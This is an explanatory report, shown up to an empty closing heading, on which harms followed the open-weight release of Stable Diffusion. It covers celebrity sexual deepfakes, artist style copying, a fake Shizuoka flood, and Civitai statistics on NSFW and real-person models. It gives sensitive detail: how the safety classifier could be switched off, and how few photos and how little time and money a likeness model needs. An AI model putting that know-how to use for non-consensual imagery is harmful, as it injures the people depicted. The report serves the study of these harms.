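# Which harms appear first when open generative models are shared and fine-tuned by online communities

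## What happens to a generative model after its weights are published?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures, sound or video after training on a large collection of examples. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Others publish them, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Since 2022, large online communities have formed around these models, in which hobbyists, artists, researchers and companies retrain them, exchange the results and build tools on them.

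Much of this activity is harmless, and some is useful, but it has also produced fake sexual images of real people, sexual images of children and imitations of living artists' work. These harms appeared at different times, and knowing which came soonest after a release, and why, can help people prepare for the next one. For example, it can help a developer decide what to filter out before publishing, or a hotline decide what its analysts should learn to recognize.

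### How an image model works, and what open weights allow

Most of the early evidence concerns image models, particularly Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model that Stability AI released with open weights in August 2022. In training, software adds varying amounts of random noise to captioned pictures, sometimes enough to leave nothing recognizable, and adjusts the weights until the model can predict what a cleaner version looks like. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. A separate text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer every step toward what the words describe.

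Early diffusion models ran the diffusion process on every pixel, which was slow. Training the strongest of them took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation by using one network to compress the picture, then running the diffusion process on the compressed version, or latent. They also posted their trained models online for others to reuse. Stable Diffusion is based on this design, which is one reason people can run it on a desktop computer.

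Comparison with a closed model from the same year shows most clearly what changes when weights are published. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 behind a closed interface. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported that it filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked prompts that asked for explicit content or named celebrities, checked the generated images, required users to register, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating these measures. Only the filtering of training data is built into the weights, while the other measures depend on each request passing through OpenAI's computers.

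Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a license, a user agreement and a classifier meant to block NSFW output ("not safe for work", a label sites use mainly for sexual and sometimes for violent content). Kamachee and colleagues judge that these measures were not a substantial barrier. Nobody can enforce terms of use against people who run a model privately, and anyone who had downloaded the system could switch off the classifier. A developer also cannot recall a published model or patch copies that others have downloaded.

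Lawful users want the same freedom. *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) describes how the entertainment company Character.ai retrained Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to keep a fictional character recognizable from one comic panel to the next. The company says that retraining an open model made pictures faster and far cheaper to produce than a closed interface would have, and gave it control of the whole process, including the choice of training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives similar reasons for the growth of open models in general. Keeping an invented character recognizable across many scenes is technically nearly the same task as doing so for a real person.

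Closed models can also be misused. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's closed model Grok made sexualized images at a peak rate of 7,751 an hour, according to a count that Kamachee and colleagues cite. But xAI could change what Grok did for all its users at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do after publishing the weights.

### Fine-tuning, DreamBooth and LoRA

A base model is the model as its developer released it. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it produces. For example, a model can be fine-tuned on a few thousand watercolors so that it produces images in that style by default. The simplest form of fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a file as large as the original.

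Two techniques made fine-tuning cheap enough for hobbyists. The first, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), teaches a model one particular subject from three to five ordinary photographs. A base model can draw dogs, but it wasn't trained on pictures of your dog, and no written description is precise enough to make up for that. DreamBooth pairs each photograph with a short label made of a rare, nearly meaningless word and a common noun, such as "dog", and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Afterward, using the rare word in a prompt produces images of that one animal. The common noun lets the model use what it already encodes about dogs in general, so it can show this one swimming, at the Acropolis or getting a haircut.

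Training on so few pictures can make the model lose its ability to generate other dogs, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift, and may limit it to the poses in the photographs. They countered both problems by also training the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that it had generated itself. They tested the method on 21 objects and 9 live subjects, including pets. On a standard measure of visual likeness, DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion scored 0.668, compared with 0.569 for Textual Inversion, which adds a new word to the model's vocabulary without changing its weights. Real photographs of the subjects scored 0.774. People who compared the results preferred DreamBooth's likenesses 68% of the time and Textual Inversion's 22%.

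The method works the same way for a person as for a dog. A deepfake model is a fine-tuned model, or a small add-on to one, made to depict an identifiable real person, and it needs similarly few pictures. Kamachee and colleagues argue that this widened the range of possible targets from public figures to anyone with a few photographs online.

The second technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, deals with size. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models, and image communities later took it up. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves these alone and trains a compact correction to them:

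W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns. It stays frozen during training, and the altered model uses W′ in its place. Training adjusts two small matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), whose product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The person training the adapter chooses the rank r, a small whole number. The constant α (alpha) sets how much the correction counts; *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes it as controlling the update's contribution to later layers.

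Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns adjusts all 1,048,576 entries. Low-rank adaptation at rank 8 instead trains two smaller matrices, B (1,024 × 8) and A (8 × 1,024). Each has 8,192 entries, so training adjusts 16,384 numbers, about 1.6% of the total. In general, for a d × k matrix at rank r, the count is r(d + k) instead of d × k, a formula that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also sets out. The share shrinks as the matrix grows, falling to about 0.4% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at the same rank.

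Hu and colleagues hypothesized that such a restricted correction could be good enough because adapting a model to a new task changes its weights in only a few independent directions. Their results supported this. On a standard set of language tests, a model with 355 million parameters averaged 88.9 after full fine-tuning and 89.0 with LoRA, which trained only 0.8 million added parameters.

The file that holds B and A for all the altered matrices is called an adapter, or commonly "a LoRA". For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One copy of the base model plus a hundred of these small files would take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. Image hobbyists save space in the same way on a smaller scale. They download the base model once, and each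 new style, character or face is then a small file that is quick to send.

Users can also combine adapters. Each adapter is a set of numbers added to the same weight matrices, so software can add two or three together or subtract one later. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes adapters as pluggable and reviews methods for mixing several. This is a problem for websites that inspect uploads one file at a time, because what a file does depends partly on what the user loads with it.

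An adapter encodes changes to particular weights in matrices of a particular size, so it works only with the base model it was trained for or a close relative. Adapters therefore accumulate around a few popular base models, which gives people who want to use them a reason to stay with those models.

### From developer to forum

Kamachee and colleagues describe the path of an open-weight model as a supply chain, with a few developers and distribution sites at the top and many people below them. The developer gives the model its general ability to make realistic images and, by choosing the training data, determines what it can depict at release. The developer then uploads the weights to a model hub, a website where users upload, find and download models and adapters. The hub mostly adds convenience by providing a page for each model, a search box, instructions and often a way to try the model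 without installing anything.

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, point out that model hubs are in an odder position than sites that host videos. A model can contain content, since it may reproduce material from its training data, but it is also a tool whose later uses the host cannot see. A moderator can judge a video by watching it, but has to guess what people will do with a model.

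Other people then modify the model. They fine-tune it, build adapters for it, merge it with other models, or quantize it, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, and describe these modifiers as a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Stable Diffusion's release helped this group grow. Diffusion models rose from under 1% of the hub's downloads to a peak of 20% about a year later, while hobbyist and online groups took a growing share of the market from large American companies.

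People who modify a model upload the result to the hub, where others modify it further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed the resulting family trees for 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct derivatives had derivatives of their own, and most of the tree descends from one of those two. The developer's conditions do not reliably carry over to derivatives. Licenses in the study tended to drift from restrictive terms toward permissive ones, sometimes contrary to what the parent model's license required.

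Further down the chain, app builders put modified models behind a simple page or chat bot, so customers need no technical skill and may not know which model they are using. Examples include Character.ai's comics tool and dozens of nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. People at every stage of the chain also use forums and chat groups to post guides, preset workflows, requests and finished pictures. A newcomer can learn from these posts in an evening what took someone else weeks to work out.

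Not everyone goes through all of these steps. A person with some skill can take a model from a hub and run it at home, which leaves no public trace beyond one more download. Evidence on misuse that relies on counting uploads or posts will therefore always miss this private use.

Two hubs account for much of what researchers can observe. Hugging Face hosts models for language, speech, images, robotics, science and other uses, and feels like a site for software engineers. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* gives 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that found 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day.

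These totals overstate how much of the material people use. About half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, and Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Engagement with a new model tends to peak almost immediately after release and, according to Hugging Face, lasts about six weeks on average. If misuse follows general interest, monitoring matters most in the first weeks after a release.

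Civitai is smaller in scope and looks more like an art site. CTPwiki's *CivitAI* describes long galleries of user pictures, from cartoons and fashion photography to extreme pornography, along with the mostly free models, adapters and tutorials used to make them. The site has since added video. Users can train adapters and generate pictures on the site, so they do not need a powerful computer. Kamachee and colleagues report Civitai's own figures for 2024: 446,000 LoRA adapters trained and 600 million images and videos downloaded. The site was still adding to its training service in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026).

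### Three meanings of "first"

At least three dates could mark when a harm first appeared. The first recorded instance is the earliest dated report that the harm occurred. The first shared tool is the earliest model or adapter suited to the harm that someone offered for download. Sustained volume begins when hotlines, researchers or others start to record the harm regularly and in large numbers.

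A harm's first reported case, the first adapter built for it, and its regular appearance can be months apart. In an invented example, a developer publishes an image model on January 1. On January 10, a newspaper reports an isolated case of someone using it to fake a photograph of a flood. The base model can make such pictures without an adapter, so nobody builds one for them until June, and fact-checkers don't start seeing them every week until September. Meanwhile, on January 20, a hobbyist uploads an adapter that imitates one living illustrator. The illustrator hears of it in March and complains publicly. By April, similar complaints are arriving every week.

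| | Fake flood photographs | Copies of an illustrator's style | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded instance | January 10 | March 15 | Flood photographs |
| First shared tool | June 1 | January 20 | Illustrator's style |
| Sustained volume | September | April | Illustrator's style |

A timeline based on newspaper archives would put the flood photographs first, while one based on a hub's upload dates would put the style copies first, and neither would be wrong.

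Each date can also be misleading. The first recorded instance depends on who was looking. A fake picture of a film star reaches the newspapers within days, but one of a schoolteacher may never be recorded. Upload dates are more reliable. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face has logged the creation date of every model since March 2, 2022, which covers the whole period since Stable Diffusion. But a later survey may miss models that their makers or the site deleted early, and an upload proves only that a tool was available. Sustained volume comes closest to measuring harm, but it is the slowest and least precise of the three. It depends on when an organization began to count and on how many cases qualify as sustained volume, for which there is no agreed threshold.

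### Adult content and the abuse of real people

A good deal of what people make with open image models is sexual, and much of that is lawful, such as drawings and images of invented adults or of real adults who agreed to it. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, and its victims are mostly women and girls. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated material, is a separate category because a child cannot consent.

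Studies often count lawful adult content and NCII together, usually under the NSFW label. This is partly because searching for NCII directly exposes researchers to legal and ethical trouble, and the people who make it tend to do so in secret. Kamachee and colleagues therefore assumed that a model's use for NSFW content in general tracks its use for NCII. To compare models on Civitai, they ran each search with the site's NSFW filter off and then on, and took the difference. The two are also hard to separate technically, since a model needs much the same abilities to make a consensual image as an abusive one. NSFW tags also don't record whether anyone consented.

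NSFW counts can overstate or understate harm to real people. They include a lot of cartoon and anime art that depicts no real person. The Pony models, a popular family on Civitai first made to draw *My Little Pony* characters better, specialize in this art. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that none of the video models they examined seemed to lean toward unrealistic material, though they based this on browsing, not a count. The opposite error gets less attention. An adapter that reproduces a real woman's face may carry no NSFW tag because on its own it makes only ordinary portraits, so a count of NSFW models will miss it however people use it. A rise in NSFW uploads is therefore decent evidence that people have begun adapting a base model for sexual content, but weak evidence of how many real people they have harmed.

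## Which misuses were reported in the first months after Stable Diffusion came out in 2022?

The earliest reported abuse of Stable Diffusion happened before its public release. Stability AI released the model in two stages. On August 10, 2022, it announced that about 1,000 researchers would get access, according to the trade publication ActuIA. More than 10,000 testers had already used the model through a chat server, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* put their output at 1.7 million images a day. Researchers had to apply for the weights, a precaution against misuse, according to the digital art site 80 Level. Their license also forbade them to share the weights without consent. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Rombach and Esser, 2022) replaced those terms with an open license dated August 22.

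Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before the public release. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, concerns users of the anonymous message board 4chan who reportedly used a leaked copy to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The database dates this to August 17, five days before the release.

The entry describes something people did, not just discussed, but its only source is a TechCrunch report, *Deepfakes: Uncensored AI art model prompts ethics questions*. The article describes the model's swift uptake "in its first week", which could be counted from either stage of the release, so the date may be off by several days. Other accounts support the order of events but don't establish the exact day. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who wrote about the episode that autumn, say that the weights leaked a few days before August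 22. ActuIA also mentions the leak and the nude images of celebrities on 4chan. Both accounts may have relied on the same press coverage.

The people on 4chan probably needed no fine-tuning. The public version, 1.4, was the researchers' version 1.3 with a few extra training steps, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. So a leaked research copy would have been almost the same base model that everyone could download days later. In the week of the release, the technology blogger Andy Baio pointed out in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022) that this model could already produce recognizable celebrities, nudity or both together. People had been making fake images of public figures since at least August 17, if the database has the date right, but on August 18 ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) still discussed such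 images as an ethical worry about the coming release.

### Reddit's bans

On August 24, 2022, Reddit banned three forums devoted to NSFW images made with Stable Diffusion. The model had been publicly released two days earlier, a date also given in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022). Baio reproduced one forum's ban notice, which cited Reddit's rule against non-consensual intimate media, and presumed that a rush of fake nudes of famous women had led to the bans. An entry of the same date in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), gives the same reason, though an AI system wrote its summary from news coverage.

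The bans are better evidence than the 4chan entry because a platform acted on what its own users had posted and gave a reason. They are still weak evidence of how many images there were, since nobody published a count. The practice was not new. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and almost all of those showed women. In their view, Stable Diffusion mainly removed most of the work. Users could type a description, whereas earlier methods required many pictures of the target, a lot of time or some skill.

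One of the banned forums was Unstable Diffusion, a community for generated adult images that outlasted the ban. By November it had a server on the chat service Discord, and Gupta's *Unstable Diffusion* (2022) had discussed the ethical problems it raised. The group was also planning to raise money for unrestricted image models. Much adult imagery is lawful, so the group's survival is weaker evidence of harm than the ban on its forum.

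The first targets were celebrities, but private individuals were already at risk. The Decoder's *Undressed by a prompt* (2022) reported that the artist Denis Shiryaev found it easy to turn a single photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude using the base model and an editing tool. He published the result as a warning. His test shows that the abuse was possible in 2022, but it doesn't document anyone doing it to a private person.

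### A fake flood in Japan

On September 26, five weeks after the release, a Twitter user posted three images of submerged houses and streets made with Stable Diffusion. The caption called them drone photographs from Shizuoka, a Japanese prefecture that a typhoon had struck two days earlier. According to Journalism.co.uk's *Is AI text-to-image technology blurring the lines between fact and fiction?*, the post gathered more than 5,600 retweets before people began to question it, and local journalists were among those who shared it. The poster told a newspaper that they had expected people to spot the fakes by zooming in.

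Someone who posted fake photos of flooding in Shizuoka, Japan, confessed about 12 hours later and apologized to the flood's real victims. The prefecture told fact-checkers that some areas had flooded, but not on the scale in the pictures. Unseen Japan reports that the poster used Stable Diffusion, which is slightly less certain than the hoax itself. Ma (馬麗昕), in *靜岡假水災照片的警示 AI製圖潛藏的謠言威脅*, written for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, reports that Japanese fact-checkers entered a short description into Stable Diffusion and got very similar pictures, down to the reflections and the color of the water. This is consistent with Unseen Japan's report, although other generators might have produced similar pictures. Either way, the base model was enough without fine-tuning, since a flood scene doesn't require a particular person's face.

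Misleading news pictures therefore appeared only weeks after sexual deepfakes. But this was one incident, and open weights may have made little difference to it, because OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, its closed-weight generator, to everyone that same month. Ma describes a DALL-E 2 picture of a supposed lost civilization in Antarctica that other people later spread as proof of a government cover-up. By contrast, Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive images, despite many attempts. The celebrity nudes are therefore a stronger example of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow.

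### Copying living artists

Imitation of living artists also began within days of the release. In his August essay, Baio found that NightCafe, a commercial service that had adopted Stable Diffusion, was encouraging paying customers to request pictures in the styles of named living artists. One artist on its list had already objected to the practice. Style imitation therefore appeared at almost the same time as sexual deepfakes. Which came first depends largely on whether the August 17 date is reliable, so the two can't be ranked with confidence.

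Again, the base model could imitate an artist without fine-tuning if its training data included plenty of the artist's work. Faces were limited in the same way, and the model drew one Hollywood star well but could not produce a recognizable picture of another. It had not learned Baio's face either, although many photographs of him were online.

DreamBooth removed this limit. Google announced the technique on August 26 but withheld its code, citing the risk that people would use it to mislead viewers. Eleven days later, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business published a working version for Stable Diffusion, and others soon made it faster and easier to use. That autumn Baio used a video tutorial and a rented graphics processor to fine-tune the model on 30 photographs of himself, and this time it reproduced his likeness. Baio's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) puts the time at about 20 minutes and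 the cost at $0.40.

*Invasive Diffusion*, an article Andy Baio published in November 2022, describes how fine-tuning affected one artist. A Reddit user had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by a Los Angeles illustrator and released the model under an open license. Anyone who included her name in a prompt could generate images in her style. She learned of the model from friends and fans. Baio interviewed both the illustrator and the Reddit user.

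An engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comics trained the model. He had not known her work before he stepped in to help another Reddit user who was struggling to train a model on it. He improved the selection of pictures, trained the model for about two and a half hours at a cost of less than $2, and posted it the next day.

The illustrator said she would have refused permission, and could not have given it for every picture anyway, because clients such as Disney owned some of them. She found it invasive to have her name on the tool. She also thought the imitation was shallow because it reproduced her colors and brush textures but not the expressions and characters that she believed got her hired.

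Her complaint was therefore more about consent and the use of her name than lost work, and the article mentions no commissions lost to the model. The student argued that the training was legal because nobody can copyright a style, and that the technology was coming anyway. But he conceded that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them." When he heard how she felt, he took her name off the model and added a note that she had no connection with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by a different artist.

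In *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It*, a *New York Times* essay, the cartoonist Andersen (2022) wrote that AI had reduced her life's work to an algorithm. She discussed open and closed image generators together, so her essay is better evidence of how artists felt than of the effects of open weights.

Hobbyists were sharing many other fine-tuned models that autumn. Baio counted more than 700 entries in one library on Hugging Face and listed models popular on Reddit that week, including some based on Disney films and one on K-pop singers. The K-pop model is early evidence of a shared model built to depict real people, although nothing in his account suggests a sexual purpose. Civitai, a site dedicated to fine-tuned models, opened in November. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of images made of identifiable people without their consent, traces the rapid growth in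 access to image generators to Stable Diffusion's release.

### Later evidence on copied characters

Copyright protects characters more clearly than it protects styles. Stable Diffusion could draw trademarked characters from the start, but measurements came much later. For Nikkei Asia's *AI anime flood*, reporters collected about 90,000 images from Civitai and two similar sites, PixAI and SeaArt, and compared them with popular anime. About 2,500 of the images, a little under 3%, resembled the original artwork, according to a summary by tech360.tv (2024).

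For around 90% of the images whose prompts Nikkei analyzed, the user had typed the character's name, which suggests that most of the copying was deliberate rather than an accident of the training data. The 3% figure doesn't apply to AI images in general, because Nikkei chose series with the highest revenue or the largest audiences. A resemblance is also not necessarily an infringement.

Japanese law makes this harm hard to count. According to Nieman Lab, the anime industry has long tolerated fan-made comics that use its characters, partly because they promote the originals. AI images raise a legal problem there only when they are identical or very close to pictures used in training. In January 2025, SoraNews24 (2025) reported copyright charges over the sale of AI-made posters of anime characters. People were already sharing models trained on famous cartoons in the autumn of 2022, but dating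 this harm by its court cases would place it more than two years after Stable Diffusion's release.

### How users reacted to version 2.0

Stability AI removed NSFW images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said this was to protect children, writing, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (The Decoder, *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*). A model trained on both can combine them. Fortune (2023) instead linked the change to reports of users making nude pictures inspired by celebrities. The two explanations are compatible, but only the second refers to abuse already reported at the time. Records of AI-generated CSAM begin in 2023.

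Many users were angry, and some accused the company of censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing certain things, so nobody should restrict the new tools either. Mostaque replied that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model trained on both children and NSFW content. He also told users they could add adult material back by fine-tuning.

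The other complaint was that artists' names no longer worked in prompts. Naming one popular game artist, for example, no longer produced his style. Creative Bloq reported this as a deliberate restriction on artists' styles and celebrity likenesses. Mostaque denied having removed artists from the training data and said the cause was a new text encoder. The old encoder came from OpenAI, whose training data had included "loads of celebrities and artists," but the new encoder's training data did not.

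If he was right, an engineering change had made two kinds of imitation harder more or less by accident. He again advised people who missed the old results to "fine-tune back in" whatever they wanted. He compared the base model to a pizza base, with the community supplying the toppings.

The protests show how much some users valued adult images, famous faces and artists' styles, which they could get from version 1 without extra work, but we can't tell from them how many of those users had been abusing real people.

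### Fears without a recorded case

Commentators in these months also predicted harms for which they had no recorded case. Baio expected people to train models on pictures of former partners and colleagues and combine these with the NSFW models that were beginning to appear. Casper and colleagues warned of blackmail and harassment. They described severe harm to a journalist, but it came from an earlier deepfake, not Stable Diffusion. Private abuse of the kind they predicted would rarely have become public anyway.

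Political fakes are the hardest to link to Stable Diffusion. In 2022, WIRED wrote that users had discussed deepfakes of politicians, but that it was unclear whether anyone had made them. A Journalism.co.uk article that autumn mentioned AI-generated videos and images of two former American presidents and the president of Ukraine, without naming the tools. Later records are also unclear about the tools used. A fake video of Japan's prime minister spread widely in October 2023, but the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Japanese Prime Minister Spreads on Social Media* (2023) does not identify an open model. The AI Incident Database has a report on a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, but its attribution to "a model like Stable Diffusion" is only a guess.

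Stable Diffusion could draw well-known public figures from the start, and somebody may well have used it to make political fakes in August 2022, though there is no dated case confirmed to have used an open model. It would therefore be wrong to call political fakes a late harm of open models.

The table orders the harms by their earliest dated source in these accounts.

| Harm | Earliest dated source | What it records | Was fine-tuning needed? |
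|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of celebrities | August 17, 2022 (AI Incident Database); Reddit's bans on August 24 | Acts; the first date is uncertain | No |
| Imitation of well-known living artists | Week of August 22, 2022 (Baio) | A commercial service encouraging it | No |
| Fake photographs of a disaster | September 26, 2022 (Ma) | An act that the poster admitted | No |
| A model trained on one illustrator's work | November 2022 (Baio) | An act that both sides described | Yes |
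| Models trained on famous cartoons | November 2022 (Baio) | Shared tools | Yes, though the base model could draw some characters |
| Fake nudes of private individuals | 2022 (The Decoder) | A demonstration | No |
| CSAM | November 2022 (The Decoder) | The developer's concern; recorded cases date from 2023 | Not established in these months |
| Fakes of politicians made with an open model | 2022 (WIRED) | Talk; no confirmed case | Not for the best-known politicians |

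## What do the model-sharing sites show about early misuse?

Nobody counted how often each kind of misuse happened in 2022, though the incidents themselves are dated. Model hubs allow some counting because every public upload has a record with a date, tags and a running download count. Four research teams have analyzed these records on Civitai, the largest hub devoted to image models. Their figures cover roughly the site's first two years and show which tools people shared and requested, but much less about how people used them privately.

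### The site's first months

Civitai opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion's release. Its founder, Justin Maier, described how it began in an interview with Sharon Goldman, reprinted in AIPressRoom's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. He had joined the Stable Diffusion community that autumn, when hobbyists were working out how to "put themselves into a model", and he made a model of each member of his family. The site launched with 50 models, which he thought were about all that people had made in the previous three months. It had 100,000 users by January 2023 and a million by March.

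Some of the earliest models of real people were family portraits. Maier knew before the launch that people were also using Stable Diffusion to make NSFW pictures, so he gave visitors control over what they saw. He chose not to ban adult content because he feared that a ban would stunt the community. Hobbyists were already working on both likenesses and nudity, which sexual deepfakes combine, when the site opened.

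### How the share of sexual images grew

The longest series of figures is in Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). They collected the records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models and other add-ons that users had posted on Civitai by the end of 2024. Civitai uses automatic classifiers and some manual review to rate every picture on a scale from PG (safe for all ages) through PG-13, R and X to XXX. Wagner and Cetinic counted everything above PG as NSFW.

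| Month | Images posted | Share rated above PG |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 3,451 | 12% |
| December 2022 | 5,976 | 26% |
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
| February 2023 | 65,916 | 51% |
| August 2023 | 334,493 | 45% |
| December 2023 | 661,746 | 56% |
| April 2024 | 1,854,660 | 73% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

The share rose from an eighth to a half in three months, stayed near a half for most of 2023, and rose again to about four-fifths by the middle of 2024. Most of what people posted at first was therefore harmless by the site's own rating. But the first figure is based on only 419 pictures, so a few busy users could have changed it a lot.

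PG-13 covers revealing clothes and light gore, so the 80% in December 2024 does not measure pornography. Wagner and Cetinic also warn that automatic classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. This matters because their software found roughly six women for every man in a sample of about 40,000 images from the site.

Deleted pictures are also missing, since the team could only collect what was still online. An earlier dataset by Palmini and the same two researchers, *Civiverse* (2024), contained 405,920 images from October 2023, while the later one contains 388,600 from that month. Deletions may explain the difference, though the collection methods may also have differed. Whatever the cause, it did not noticeably change the NSFW share, which was 55% in both datasets.

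Civitai's users asked for sexual content far more often than people on comparable services. In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran about 1.5 million of the site's prompts through an OpenAI filter that scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1. The average score was 0.286, compared with 0.005 for prompts from Stable Diffusion's own Discord server and 0.007 for prompts from Midjourney, a closed image generator that rejects NSFW content. The Discord users had a model from the same family, so much of the gap must come from who used Civitai and what the site allowed.

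Most sexual images came from models that were not built to make them. According to Wei and colleagues, 88% of the images Civitai flagged as NSFW came from models it had not flagged. For about two-fifths of those images, the user had written an explicit prompt. A timeline based on the upload dates of NSFW models would therefore miss most of this activity and might date its start too late.

### Models made to depict real people

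Wei and colleagues collected 87,042 models and 2.7 million images that users had posted by December 15, 2023. Civitai had marked 13,516 of the models, or 15.5%, as depicting a real person. A year later, Wagner and Cetinic found the equivalent mark on 33,804 adapters, or 15.3% of all adapters. The number of deepfake models had grown two and a half times, but their share of the site had hardly changed. Over the same year, sexual images rose from just over half of posts to four-fifths.

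*Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, used a different label, the "Celebrity" tag that uploaders on Civitai could add to their own models. In total, 34,439 models carried the tag, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 each. The first of these models appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a newer open model called Flux came out, and users uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024 alone.

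The number of "Celebrity" tags, which uploaders applied, is within 2% of the number of real-person marks, which the site recorded. This agreement makes the estimated scale more credible. However, nobody has checked how far the two lists overlap, and both depend on labels that uploaders could leave off or get wrong.

Hawkins and colleagues therefore also labeled models by hand. They took 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" in the name, excluding those with few downloads. They then judged from names and descriptions whether each model depicted an identifiable person. Just over 2,000 did, and 96% of those depicted women (95% among the Stable Diffusion models alone).

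Deepfake models were much more common on Civitai than on Hugging Face, the larger and more technical hub. The sample included 799 deepfake models for Stable Diffusion on Civitai, 11% of that group, but only 11 on Hugging Face, or 0.3%. Models with openly sexual names were slightly more common on Hugging Face. Someone who monitored only Hugging Face would have found the sexual models but missed nearly all the deepfake models.

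The people depicted were mostly performers. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Forty-six depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult films and 13 internet personalities. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify 8,243 people from file names. Acting was the most common profession for both sexes, followed by adult performance among the women and being a public figure among the men. Most of those identified were associated with richer countries, above all the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

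Wei and colleagues counted only 841 images made with models of politicians, compared with 50,843 made with models of actresses. Few of Civitai's users seem to have been interested in making political fakes, or at least in posting them there, even though such fakes dominated much of the public worry about deepfakes.

All these methods are more likely to identify famous people. A language model, for instance, can identify only people who have public information about them. Even so, Hawkins and colleagues came across a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

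Training a model to reproduce someone's likeness took little effort. Some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures of their subject, but many uploaders reported using as few as 20, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a high-end home computer. Baio had trained one almost as quickly in the autumn of 2022 for less than a dollar, so the cost was already trivial when Civitai opened. Hawkins and colleagues link the growth in deepfake models to cheaper fine-tuning, but better base models, easier software and a larger audience probably explain more of the later growth.

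### How many people made them

A fairly small group of users uploaded most of the "Celebrity" models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded at least one, with an average of 12 each. Of these, 1,397 had uploaded exactly one. The other 1,407, including one user who had uploaded 975, accounted for about 96% of the total.

Only a minority of the site's model makers made deepfake models. Wei and colleagues found that more than 58% of creators with at least three models had made none with a sexual or deepfake theme. Posting sexual images was much more common. Among users with at least three images, 95% had posted at least one with a sexual tag, and 30% had posted only images with such tags.

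Money can't have been much of a motive for most uploaders. Users could tip each other in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per thousand, and all the "Celebrity" models together had earned almost 1.5 million Buzz, or roughly $1,500, which is about four cents a model. Reputation may have mattered more, since the site ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. Wagner and Cetinic criticize the leaderboard for counting YouTubers and Instagram users as celebrities.

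### What people paid others to make

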